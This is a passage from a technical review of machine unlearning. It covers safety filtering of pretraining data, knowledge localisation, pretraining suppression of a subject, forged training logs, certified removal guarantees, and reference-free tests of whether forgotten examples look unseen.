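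A model can learn to notice a subject it knows little about, which partly answers Barez and colleagues' concern that a model without hazardous knowledge may fail to notice a hazard. But the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so they may not be able to judge which medical questions matter.

### What filters miss

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in Deep Ignorance has a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, meaning that it catches 98% of the documents it is meant to catch and that 44% of the documents it removes are on the subject. The filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. If those rates held across the pretraining data, it removed on-subject documents amounting to about 3.7% of the corpus and missed about another 0.08%. In a corpus of 100 million documents, it would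 miss roughly 76,000, three times as many as in the collection O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning. It would therefore be wrong to say that the filtered models had never seen the subject, but they still scored at chance in the stricter format, so the missed documents taught them little that the questions measure.

Filtering errors bias the comparison between an unlearned model and the reference model. Hazardous documents that the filter missed give the reference model too much knowledge of the hazardous subject, so an unlearned model can match it while keeping some of that knowledge. The 56% of removed documents that were not on the subject leave the reference model with too little knowledge of other things, so collateral damage from an unlearning method can look like correct removal.

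To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford deliberately made their classifier worse. If it is right with probability a, and they flip each of its labels with probability r, the new error rate is

$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

The best classifier has a = 0.89, so flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to 19%. The first few extra errors weakened filtering considerably, and later ones made less difference. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious. This works better in larger models, which can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data, but it lowers performance generally.

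In a cleaner test, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as a harmless forget set. Since they knew which stories were Spanish, they could let a chosen share of them past the filter. The filtered model's knowledge of Spanish rose quickly when even a few stories got through.

Their alternative is knowledge localisation, which keeps the target data in training but confines what the model learns from it to a part of the network that the developer can delete. They reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. Training then depends on the label:

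- text labelled Spanish changes only the reserved part;
- text labelled English runs with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it;
- unlabelled text changes everything, as in normal training.

At the end, the reserved weights were set to zero. Unlabelled Spanish stories changed mainly these weights, even though nothing confined the updates to them. Once these weights begin to specialise in Spanish, they seem to absorb most of what the model learns from further Spanish text.

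Shilov and colleagues measure how much escapes. They find the number of Spanish tokens, T_equivalent, that an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as the localised model does after deletion. They then divide by the number of Spanish tokens that went unlabelled:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{T_{\text{equivalent}}}{T_{\text{unlabelled}}}.$$

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, and the model ended up as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on 965,000. The ratio of the second number to the first, called leakage, is 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because every token the filter misses counts as ordinary training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest was far smaller than commercial models.

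A repeat of the experiment used biology articles in Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Biology is still a harmless substitute, but the labelling errors are real, since Wikipedia's own classifier supplied the labels and articles on other subjects contain some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The localised model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model did, but it also lost some general ability, equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less computation.

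A model trained on every biology article therefore ended up with less knowledge of biology than models trained without them. In the Spanish experiment, where a perfect filter was possible, the localised model came close to the perfectly filtered one but did not surpass it, and Shilov and colleagues treat perfect filtering as the ideal. The Wikipedia result shows that a reference built with a realistic filter can fall short of that ideal by enough to change the ranking of methods, not that localisation beats a true reference.

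The three filtered Wikipedia models relearned biology at similar speeds. The weakly filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 85 million tokens of biology, and the other two did so after 92 million. A model unlearned with RMU took 13 million. At least in this case, the narrow and broader reference models differed much less from each other than from the model produced by ordinary unlearning.

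The reference loses its value when labelling errors are more serious. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data and treated the rest as safe. The model trained on the filtered data then predicted the restricted subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. A removal method could match this reference while leaving most of the knowledge in place. Their own form of localisation, which adds a separate removable module for each subject, lowered that figure to 60%.

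Researchers may not notice such errors if they sort their test documents with the same classifier that filtered the training data. Medical text that the classifier misses then counts as general text in both the training data and the test documents. Tests from an independent source, such as exam questions, reduce this risk.

### Harder to teach than a model that never saw the data

These studies all treat filtering as the standard to reach, or at least as the strongest available defence. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer can do better by both filtering out a subject and actively suppressing it during pretraining. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens.

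After every 50 ordinary training steps, the DETER model also takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which makes it slightly worse at predicting medical text. Gradient ascent often severely damages a finished model, as the MUSE results showed. Here, the ordinary training between these steps can repair much of the damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical articles and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such articles. The table gives the counts in millions, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. RMU was applied to the document-filtered model.

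| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER needed three times as much fine-tuning as document filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest. Its loss on general text was at most 0.04 higher than the unfiltered model's. Its loss on biology text rose more, though in the largest model it rose less than with token filtering or RMU.

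A model can therefore be more robust than one that never saw the data. A network with random weights has never seen any medical text, yet it would take far longer to teach medicine than a filtered model, because it would have to learn English first. A filtered model already knows English and a good deal of biology, and medicine builds on both. How well it resists learning the missing subject depends on how much its other knowledge helps, and DETER seems to make that knowledge less helpful. On the robustness score that Lee and colleagues used for UNDO, where 1 means as resistant as the reference, a DETER model could score above 1.

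In the largest model, DETER raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 4.1 over the unfiltered model, while filtering alone raised it by 1.3. DETER would therefore look like a failure if judged by its distance from the reference. That distance would matter if a patient wanted her records deleted, because the model's unusual ignorance would reveal that someone had targeted the subject. But it is an advantage when the aim is to keep a capability out of reach, and a developer who insisted on matching the reference would be giving up protection.

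One reason for caution is that the document-filtered models had probably seen some medical text in the pages that remained, so DETER may partly be cancelling out what the filter missed. That seems unlikely to explain a factor of 20, because token filtering, which also removes medical passages from those pages, gained only a factor of two. But Glarou and Jaggi had no perfectly filtered model to test this. They also pretrained each model with only one seed. When they continued fine-tuning the two largest models well past the point in the table, DETER remained behind document filtering on medical questions but ended level with token filtering.

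Every filtered model eventually matched the unfiltered one, and even the largest DETER model needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of its pretraining data. These figures are not comparable with the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, which tested whether a model could answer questions about the subject. The DETER models only had to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did, which may partly be a matter of vocabulary and format.

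One of Glarou and Jaggi's side experiments shows that judging removal before any fine-tuning can be misleading. Training algorithms keep running averages of recent updates, and DETER keeps separate averages for its ordinary steps and its gradient ascent steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used shared averages for both kinds of step in the smallest model, medical loss rose by 11.0 instead of 0.5, so the model appeared to have lost far more medical knowledge. Yet it needed slightly less fine-tuning to catch up, and its loss on biology rose by 25.6 instead of 0.6.

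### Models of genomes and proteins

Some developers of biological models have filtered the hazardous subject itself out of their training data for safety. Evo 2's training data, about 9 trillion letters of DNA, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

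Virus families have an official classification, so a filter for them has much clearer boundaries than one for "text relevant to biological weapons". The developer still has to decide how broadly to filter. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that excluding a single species gives little protection, because what a model learns about closely related species carries over to the excluded one.

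Evo 2 is a poor reference because it has no unfiltered version to compare it with. Other researchers improved its performance on human viruses by fine-tuning it, but they couldn't tell how much of the performance lost to filtering they had recovered. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison possible for proteins by training models of the same design on filtered and unfiltered data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured how well the models predict viral proteins and the effects of mutations, but stress that none of their tests measures the ability to cause harm.

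Filtering out viruses limited how much larger models improved on viral proteins, but not on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues tested predictions about mutations by measuring the rank correlation between the model's scores and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version but only 0.071 for the version trained without viruses. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

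The filters also varied in breadth, so the resulting models serve as narrow and broad references for the same subject. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8%. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing 42 times as much data increased the damage to predictions of viral proteins by a factor of only 1.6. Performance on other proteins hardly changed, so a developer can choose the broad reference for this subject with little loss elsewhere, which is rarely possible with text.

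Fine-tuning again undid the protection easily, restoring the lost performance at every model size for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and so did the share of pretraining tokens needed, which is the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for language models. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to say whether proteins really differ from text here. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of such models but doesn't block it.

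### What developers disclose

By early 2026, most leading AI companies were using some basic data filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues found that, by 2025, several such companies had mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result.

Outsiders therefore can't use these commercial models as references. If a filtered model does badly on questions about pathogens, the cause may be the filter, later training to refuse, or a general weakness in biology. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the filter's error rates and an unfiltered model trained in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models, and suggest using them to test unlearning methods. A researcher could apply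 a method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. Wei and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the Hubble models, but not for a hazardous subject.

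## Can removal be defined by a guarantee about the procedure?

Publishing a model's weights can't prove that the model never trained on certain documents. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with the documents and training without them can lead to the same weights. They concluded that a definition of unlearning has to describe the procedure, not the model it produces.

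### Forged training steps

Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples. At each step, the training program calculates how each example in the batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Two different batches can produce the same average change. In the two-number program from the first section, a result of 5 could be the average of 2 and 8 or of 4 and 6. A developer who has to remove the 8 could keep the 5 and say it came from 4 and 6.

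Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They imagine an auditor who asks for a log of the training run, containing the weights at every step and the batch that led to the next ones. The auditor repeats each step and accepts the log if every result is within a tolerance τ of the recorded weights. Let w_t be the weights at step t, and g(w_t, B) the weights after a step on batch B. A forger leaves the recorded weights alone and replaces each batch that contained the forgotten example with another batch B̃_t, chosen so that

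$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, \tilde B_t) \rVert \le \tau.$$

The log then passes, although the forgotten example helped to produce the weights.

They tried this on LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. To forge a step that had used the target image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the batch whose update came closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step landed about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded weights. Even when they used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

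These errors are tiny, but replacing one image also changes a step very little. With the learning rate of 0.01 and a batch of 1,000, it moves the weights by only 0.00001 times the difference between the two images' gradients. Whether a forged log passes therefore depends on how much error the auditor allows. The auditor has to allow some, because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

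Later work makes forging look harder. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how many possible data points could stand in for a given one, if their gradients may differ by at most ε. They showed that the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is the number of directions in which changing the point hardly affects the gradient. In linear regression r is 2, so for points with 10 values the exponent is 4. A tolerance ten times stricter then makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. A random data point is therefore very unlikely to work as a forgery, and one built for the purpose would probably look unusual, which an auditor could test for. Dixit and colleagues also cite experiments in which forged batches caused larger errors than ordinary hardware differences do.

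This helps an auditor who has the full log. But the forgeries in the LeNet5 experiment consisted of ordinary images from the same dataset, so a test for unusual data might miss them. A definition based on a single set of weights still fails even when forgeries are rare, because one successful forgery is enough to show that the weights don't determine the data.

Forging is a much weaker objection to definitions that compare distributions of models. The two-number program can return 5 whether or not the 8 is in the list, but the distribution of its results changes. It returns 6, 7 and 19 a tenth of the time each when the 8 is in the list, and never when it isn't.

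Thudi and colleagues argue that forging can also match distributions, because a developer could choose the probabilities of picking each batch so that training without the forgotten example produces the same distribution of models as training with it. But choosing those probabilities changes the training algorithm. The retraining distribution comes from running the original algorithm, with its usual way of picking batches, on the retain set, and a forger can't alter that. So the objection works against Cao and Yang's criterion, which accepts any system that retraining could have produced, but not against the equality in distribution that Ginart and colleagues required. Thudi and colleagues grant that certified methods give rigorous guarantees about models, but add that someone must still check that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

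### What a certificate promises

Certified removal is a proof, based on how a removal procedure works, that its output is statistically close to that of retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the standard definition. Let A be the training algorithm and M the removal procedure. For every dataset D, every record x in it and every set T of possible models, (ε, δ)-certified removal requires

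$$P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big) + \delta,$$

$$P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big) + \delta.$$

The number ε limits how much more likely any result can be under one procedure than under the other, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the removal is exact.

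To see what a given ε means, suppose a tester examines a model and must decide whether it was unlearned or retrained. Let T be the set of models that the tester flags as unlearned, and suppose this includes 5% of retrained models. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, then by the first inequality the tester flags at most e^0.1 × 5%, or about 5.5%, of unlearned models. For large ε, applying the second inequality to the models that the tester doesn't flag gives a stricter limit.

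| ε | Largest share of unlearned models the tester can detect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 99.4% |

With an ε of 0.1, the tester can do little better than someone who flags 5% of models at random, while an ε of 3 guarantees almost nothing. A certificate's ε limits every possible test, including ones not yet invented. The organisers of the unlearning competition could only estimate ε from particular tests, and a better test might have given a higher number.

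That includes tests that change the model. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, prove that such a guarantee still holds after any further processing of the unlearned model. Fine-tuning is one kind of processing, so a model with a small ε must behave much like a reference model in a relearning test. The student that Lee and colleagues made from their original model regained Korean much faster than the reference learned it, so it could not have had a guarantee with a small ε.

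### A Newton step, an error bound and noise

Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where ℓ measures the error on one example and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The loss ℓ must be convex, which together with the penalty makes L bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point w\*.

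At that point, the gradients of all the examples and the penalty cancel out. Taking out one example upsets the balance by Δ, which is that example's gradient plus its share of the penalty. If H is the curvature of the remaining loss at w\*, the removal procedure takes one Newton step:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

The average from the first section is an example. The mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 is the w that minimises the sum of (w − z)², with no penalty. At w\* = 10, the gradient of the term for 30 is 2 × (10 − 30) = −40. The other four terms each have a curvature of 2, for a total of 8. Removing the 30 with a Newton step gives 10 − 40/8 = 5, exactly the mean of the other four numbers.

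The step is exact here because a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no questions, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step lands near the new lowest point but not on it. Guo and colleagues measure the miss by the gradient that remains, since the gradient is zero only at the lowest point. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, they prove that

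$$\lVert \nabla L(w^-; D \setminus x) \rVert \le \frac{1}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}.$$

With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.1, the remaining gradient is at most 0.01.

A small error can still reveal that a record was in the training data. Suppose a model has a separate weight for each record, and retraining without a record leaves that record's weight at exactly zero. If the removal procedure leaves the weight at 0.001, the model is extremely close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at that weight can tell that the original model was trained on the record.

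To hide the error, the developer draws a random vector b before training, with standard deviation σ in each direction, and adds bᵀw to the loss. This tilts the bowl and shifts its lowest point by an amount that outsiders don't know. If removal leaves a gradient u, the unlearned model is the exact lowest point for a slightly different tilt, b − u. When u is small compared with σ, the two tilts are almost equally likely, so an outsider can't tell whether the model came from imperfect removal with tilt b or from exact retraining with tilt b − u.

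The noise therefore sets a budget. The remaining gradients from successive removals may add up to at most

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}.$$

For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4. If σ = 10 and ε = 1, the budget is 2.28, which allows 228 removals if each uses 0.01. After that, the developer has to retrain with fresh noise.

Adding more noise allows more removals but lowers accuracy, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise ten kinds of scene in a million photographs. To support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1, they accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. They could support that many removals because they calculated an error bound from the data for each deletion, which was several orders of magnitude tighter than the general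 formula's. Even this bound was far above the true error, so the classifiers could probably have supported many more.

Removing some records uses more of the budget than removing others. In a classifier for handwritten 3s and 8s, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest changes to the weights, and removing typical digits required the smallest.

### Comparing with a model that had nothing to remove

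In this scheme the reference is itself noisy, because the training algorithm is. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, chose a different reference so that training wouldn't need noise. Let Ā be the removal algorithm and S(D) a short summary of the data that it may use. They require the same two inequalities, but between

$$\bar A\big(F, A(D), S(D)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \bar A\big(\varnothing, A(D \setminus F), S(D \setminus F)\big).$$

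The second expression describes a model that never saw the forget set and then went through the removal algorithm with nothing to remove. Both models receive any noise the algorithm adds, so the developer can train normally and keep full accuracy until the first request. The algorithm needs only the summary, not the training data, and for an average the summary is the count.

This definition no longer requires the unlearned model to resemble an ordinary retrained one. An algorithm that discards the model and always returns the same random weights satisfies it with ε = 0, because both expressions give the same useless result. Sekhari and colleagues therefore add an accuracy requirement. They define deletion capacity as the largest number of records an algorithm can remove while keeping its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible.

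For n records and d parameters, their algorithm for convex losses has a capacity of about n/d^(1/4). They compare this with differential privacy, which trains a model so that no single record noticeably changes it and deletion requests require no further action. Differential privacy has a capacity of only about n/d^(1/2). With a million records and 10,000 parameters, the two formulas give 100,000 and 10,000 removals, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Huang and Canonne proved that no method can improve on the 1/d^(1/2) scaling unless it stores something besides the model.

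Huang and Canonne point out that the stored data could leak. It may also be enormous. According to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), the storage that Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm needs grows with d², where d is the number of parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters would require storing about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers, or roughly 100 exabytes at two bytes each.

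### When people decide what to delete after seeing the model

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) argues that even exact retraining can reveal a deleted record. In its example, a "model" publishes the sum of its data, which are either −2, −1 and 2 or −2, 1 and 2. The secret is whether the middle number is −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The developer then computes the new sum from scratch, which reveals the deleted middle number because the result is 2 if that number was −1 and −2 if it was 1.

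| Data | First sum | Deleted numbers | Sum after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

Someone who knows how people react but sees only the final sum can tell which middle number the developer deleted, even though the retraining was perfect and ε and δ are therefore both zero.

The secret leaks because the middle number influenced which other records stayed. Something similar could happen with real data. If a published model reveals that a certain person is in the training data, other members of her group may ask for their records to be removed. The next model will then reflect how few of them remain, which reveals that she belonged to the group even though her own record is gone.

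This is a gap in the retraining standard, because the reference model lacks the deleted record but its retain set still depends on that record. A fuller counterfactual would also undo the record's effect on other people's decisions. Had the middle number never existed, the first sum would have been 0, the person with the 2 would have left, and the final sum would have been −2 in both cases.

Gupta and colleagues earlier proposed a definition for such adaptive requests, which compares each unlearned model with retraining on whatever data is left at that point. Chourasia and Shah prove that this definition is insufficient by constructing a procedure that meets a version of it perfectly but still lets an attacker identify the record deleted at step i with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is 99.2% at the tenth step. The attacker must know how the requests depend on the published models,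 but doesn't see the requests or the earlier models.

They also found a problem that arises without adaptive requests. Some removal algorithms keep hidden intermediate results to speed up later deletions, and each new model may leak a little of what those results contain about a deleted record. Suppose an algorithm adds a coin toss to every release, and the coin lands heads 52.5% of the time if a deleted patient had a disease and 47.5% if she didn't. Retraining would use a fair coin, so each release has an ε of only about 0.05. But after 10,000 releases, an observer expects 5,250 heads if she had the disease and 4,750 if she didn't, with a standard deviation of about 50, and can easily tell which is true.

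Chourasia and Shah therefore forbid hidden intermediate results and propose a definition that doesn't use retraining as its target. The output of removal only has to be close to the output of some random procedure π that never sees the deleted record. To keep the size of the database constant, they replace a deleted record instead of leaving a gap. Let Θ_i be the model after request i, and D₀′ the initial data with the deleted record replaced. For any given way in which requests depend on published models, there must be a π such that, whatever the initial data,

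$$R_q\big(\Theta_i \,\|\, \pi(D_0')\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad R_q(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{q-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}\right)^{q}\right],$$

where R_q is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and q is greater than 1.

In the example with sums, the π closest to both outcomes picks 2 or −2 with equal probability. Its divergence from either certain outcome is log 2, so ε can't be lower than about 0.69. Chourasia and Shah prove a limit on an attacker's advantage over guessing, on a scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.69 this limit is at least 1, so the definition correctly guarantees no protection. At ε = 0.01 the advantage is at most 0.14.

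The new definition also accepts some procedures that the comparison with retraining rejects. A program that returns the same untrained model for every request has deleted the data, although its output looks nothing like a retrained model. Deeb and Roger's condition for removing a fact is similar, since it requires only that the weights not depend on the fact.

To meet the definition under adaptive requests, a developer has to protect the records that remain as well as those that leave. If the training and removal algorithms satisfy differential privacy with ε_dp, and deletion satisfies the definition with ε_dd when requests don't depend on the model, then requests that depend on up to p published models raise the total to

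$$\varepsilon_{dd} + p\,\varepsilon_{dp}.$$

With ε_dd = 0.1, ε_dp = 0.05 and p = 10, the total is 0.6. Chourasia and Shah also show that some protection for the remaining records is unavoidable. Retraining standards don't require this protection, and it can greatly reduce accuracy in large models.

### How large a network can a developer certify?

Most certified methods need a loss with a single lowest point. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves a guarantee for a regularised objective of this kind. The noise is proportional to the remaining optimisation error, so a developer who computes the new optimum more precisely needs less noise. A neural network's loss has many low points, and removing a few records may lead training to a different one, in which case the argument for the guarantee no longer works.

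One way around this is to certify only the last layer. In the experiment with a million photographs, the features came from a large network that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate covered only the linear classifiers on top. Guo and colleagues also certified the whole of a small network that recognizes house numbers. They trained its earlier layers with differential privacy and applied certified removal only to the last layer. For an overall ε of about 0.1, this gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% when they trained every layer with differential privacy.

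*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a method that works on whole networks and doesn't need a convex or smooth loss. It shrinks the original model's weights if they exceed a fixed size, then fine-tunes them on the retain set, capping every gradient and adding noise at each step. The noise gradually makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning started from the original model or a retrained one.

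That much noise can also erase what the network has learned. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image model, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the cap on the gradient stays the same, so the noise does more damage to larger networks.

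They also give a more basic reason for the loss. The guarantee holds for any starting weights, including random ones. Suppose that at ε = 1 the method fails to reach good accuracy 10% of the time when it starts from the trained model. Leaving δ aside, it can then fail at most 27% of the time when it starts from random weights, so it would train a good network from scratch at least 73% of the time in the same number of steps. This is impossible if the method is much faster than retraining. A method whose guarantee covers all starting weights therefore can't be both fast and accurate.

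Dolgova and Stich add noise to one block of weights at a time. With 100 equal blocks, the noise vector at each step is a tenth as long. They also give up the guarantee for every starting point and instead assume a limit on the distance between the original model and the model that retraining with matched random choices would produce. Together, these changes greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. But they estimate the distance instead of proving a limit on it, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is high enough. That is a substantial assumption, given that Tang and colleagues found almost nothing in common between the weights of networks trained from scratch on the same data in a different order.

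The survey *SoK* (2026) lists other methods for non-convex losses, including approximate Newton steps and updates to only the most important weights, but still describes large deep models as a barrier. Certificates for larger systems cover only a small part of each system. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze a 3-billion-parameter model and certified only a linear layer trained on its outputs.

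Their subject is a different weakness. Proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round, and over a series of deletions the rounding errors can pile up in the stored sums. The final layer may then solve the stored equations perfectly and still be too far from what retraining would give. Zhao and colleagues bound that distance without training the reference. If exact retraining would give the weights θ_R that solve Hθ = B, and P is an approximate inverse of H, then the released weights θ̃ satisfy

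$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta_R \rVert \le \frac{\rho}{1-\kappa}, \qquad \lVert P(B - H\tilde\theta)\rVert \le \rho, \quad \lVert I - PH \rVert \le \kappa < 1.$$

If ρ is 0.001 and κ is 0.5, the released layer is within 0.002 of exact retraining. The developer can withhold any model whose bound is too large. But as the example with one weight per record showed, a short distance doesn't by itself hide a deleted record, so the noise is still needed alongside this check. The check also relies on the developer to report the data honestly. For outsiders who don't trust the developer, Zhao and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs that a particular computation took place, the sort of evidence Thudi and colleagues wanted.

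### Records and capabilities

A certificate limits how much the unlearned model can differ from the reference in either direction, so it also preserves any dangerous ability that the reference has. Suppose 90% of reference models can help with some hazardous task. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, at most 11.1% of unlearned models can't help with it, so at least 88.9% still can. A stricter certificate would bring that minimum closer to 90%.

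For the same reason, a model can't have a certificate with a small ε if it resists relearning much better than the reference, as the largest DETER model does. Anyone could tell such a model from the reference by fine-tuning both.

Certificates also work best when the forget set is small. In the logistic regression example, the budget of 2.28 covered 228 removals out of about 10,000 records. The strictest filter in Deep Ignorance removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Removing the same share of 10,000 records, or 840, would use at least 8.4 units of the budget, so the developer would have to retrain several times. Removing many records in one step doesn't help, because the general error bound then grows with the square of the number removed. Guarantees for single requests also weaken as removals accumulate. Huang and Canonne show that k successive removals, each with a guarantee of ε,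 have a combined guarantee of kε, so 1,000 removals at ε = 0.1 give an ε of 100, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

When a certificate covers only the last layer, the frozen network beneath it keeps whatever it learned in pretraining. Such a certificate is enough for a deletion request if the person's record was only in the last layer's training data, but a hazardous capability would most likely be in the frozen part.

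Chourasia and Shah's definition doesn't require the unlearned model to resemble a retrained one, so a model less capable than the retrained one could satisfy it. But the definition limits only what the model reveals about records that someone has named, and a capability doesn't come with a list of records to name.

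## What can be tested without a retrained model?

Only some unlearning procedures can be certified, and so far mostly for small networks or the last layer of large ones. Developers without a certificate have to test the unlearned model itself. Some tests that need no reference model look for traces of a known forget set. Others measure what the model can do, regardless of its training data.

### Do the forgotten examples look unseen?

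*Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that training examples shape the weights together, so a model's responses to them should be statistically dependent, while its responses to unseen examples should not be.

The test splits a sample of the forget set, say 1,000 images, into two halves of n images each. Table K holds the similarity between the model's representations of every pair of images in the first half, and table L does the same for the second half. The statistic is HSIC, which is the sum that CKA uses, divided by (n − 1)².

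In CKA, the tables come from two models given the same images. Here they come from one model given different images, so there is no set way to match the images in one half with those in the other. Zhang and colleagues pair them at random 200 times, which gives 200 values. They repeat this for a sample of the retain set and for a sample the model never trained on. The forget set passes if its values are distributed more like those of the unseen sample than those of the retained one.

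This only works if retained and unseen images give different values. Zhang and colleagues check this with a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks. They reject the null hypothesis that the retained images' values are no higher than the unseen images' if the p-value is below 0.01. The p-value was about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a trained network and 0.08 for one with random weights. The tiny p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 200 values come from the same images. In one setting, randomly chosen comparison samples failed the check.

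The statistic also doesn't seem to measure what its name suggests. If every image has similarity 1 with itself, and k and l are the average similarities within the two halves, the average of HSIC over all possible pairings is

$$\frac{n^2(1-k)(1-l)}{(n-1)^3} \approx \frac{(1-k)(1-l)}{n}.$$

This depends only on how spread out the images are within each half, not on any link between the halves. With n = 500, the average is about 0.0003 if k and l are 0.6, and 0.0005 if they are 0.5. Training probably pushes the images it uses further apart, into clearer classes, which would explain why the test works. The paper's own proof is less convincing, because it cancels some terms on the grounds that the two halves are independent, and the same reasoning would also cancel the terms it keeps.

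The experiments still show that the test can detect training. Zhang and colleagues retrained a ResNet18 classifier without 10% of CIFAR-10 and tested samples of 1,000 forgotten images. The test correctly classified 94% of the samples as unseen when it used the features just before the final layer, and 87% when it used the final outputs. Smaller samples and simpler networks gave worse results. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect test, ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 across the settings they tried.

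They then applied the test to four removal methods:

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten images | Membership inference success | Forgotten samples called unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Random Labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 90.6% | 0.42 | 54% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% |

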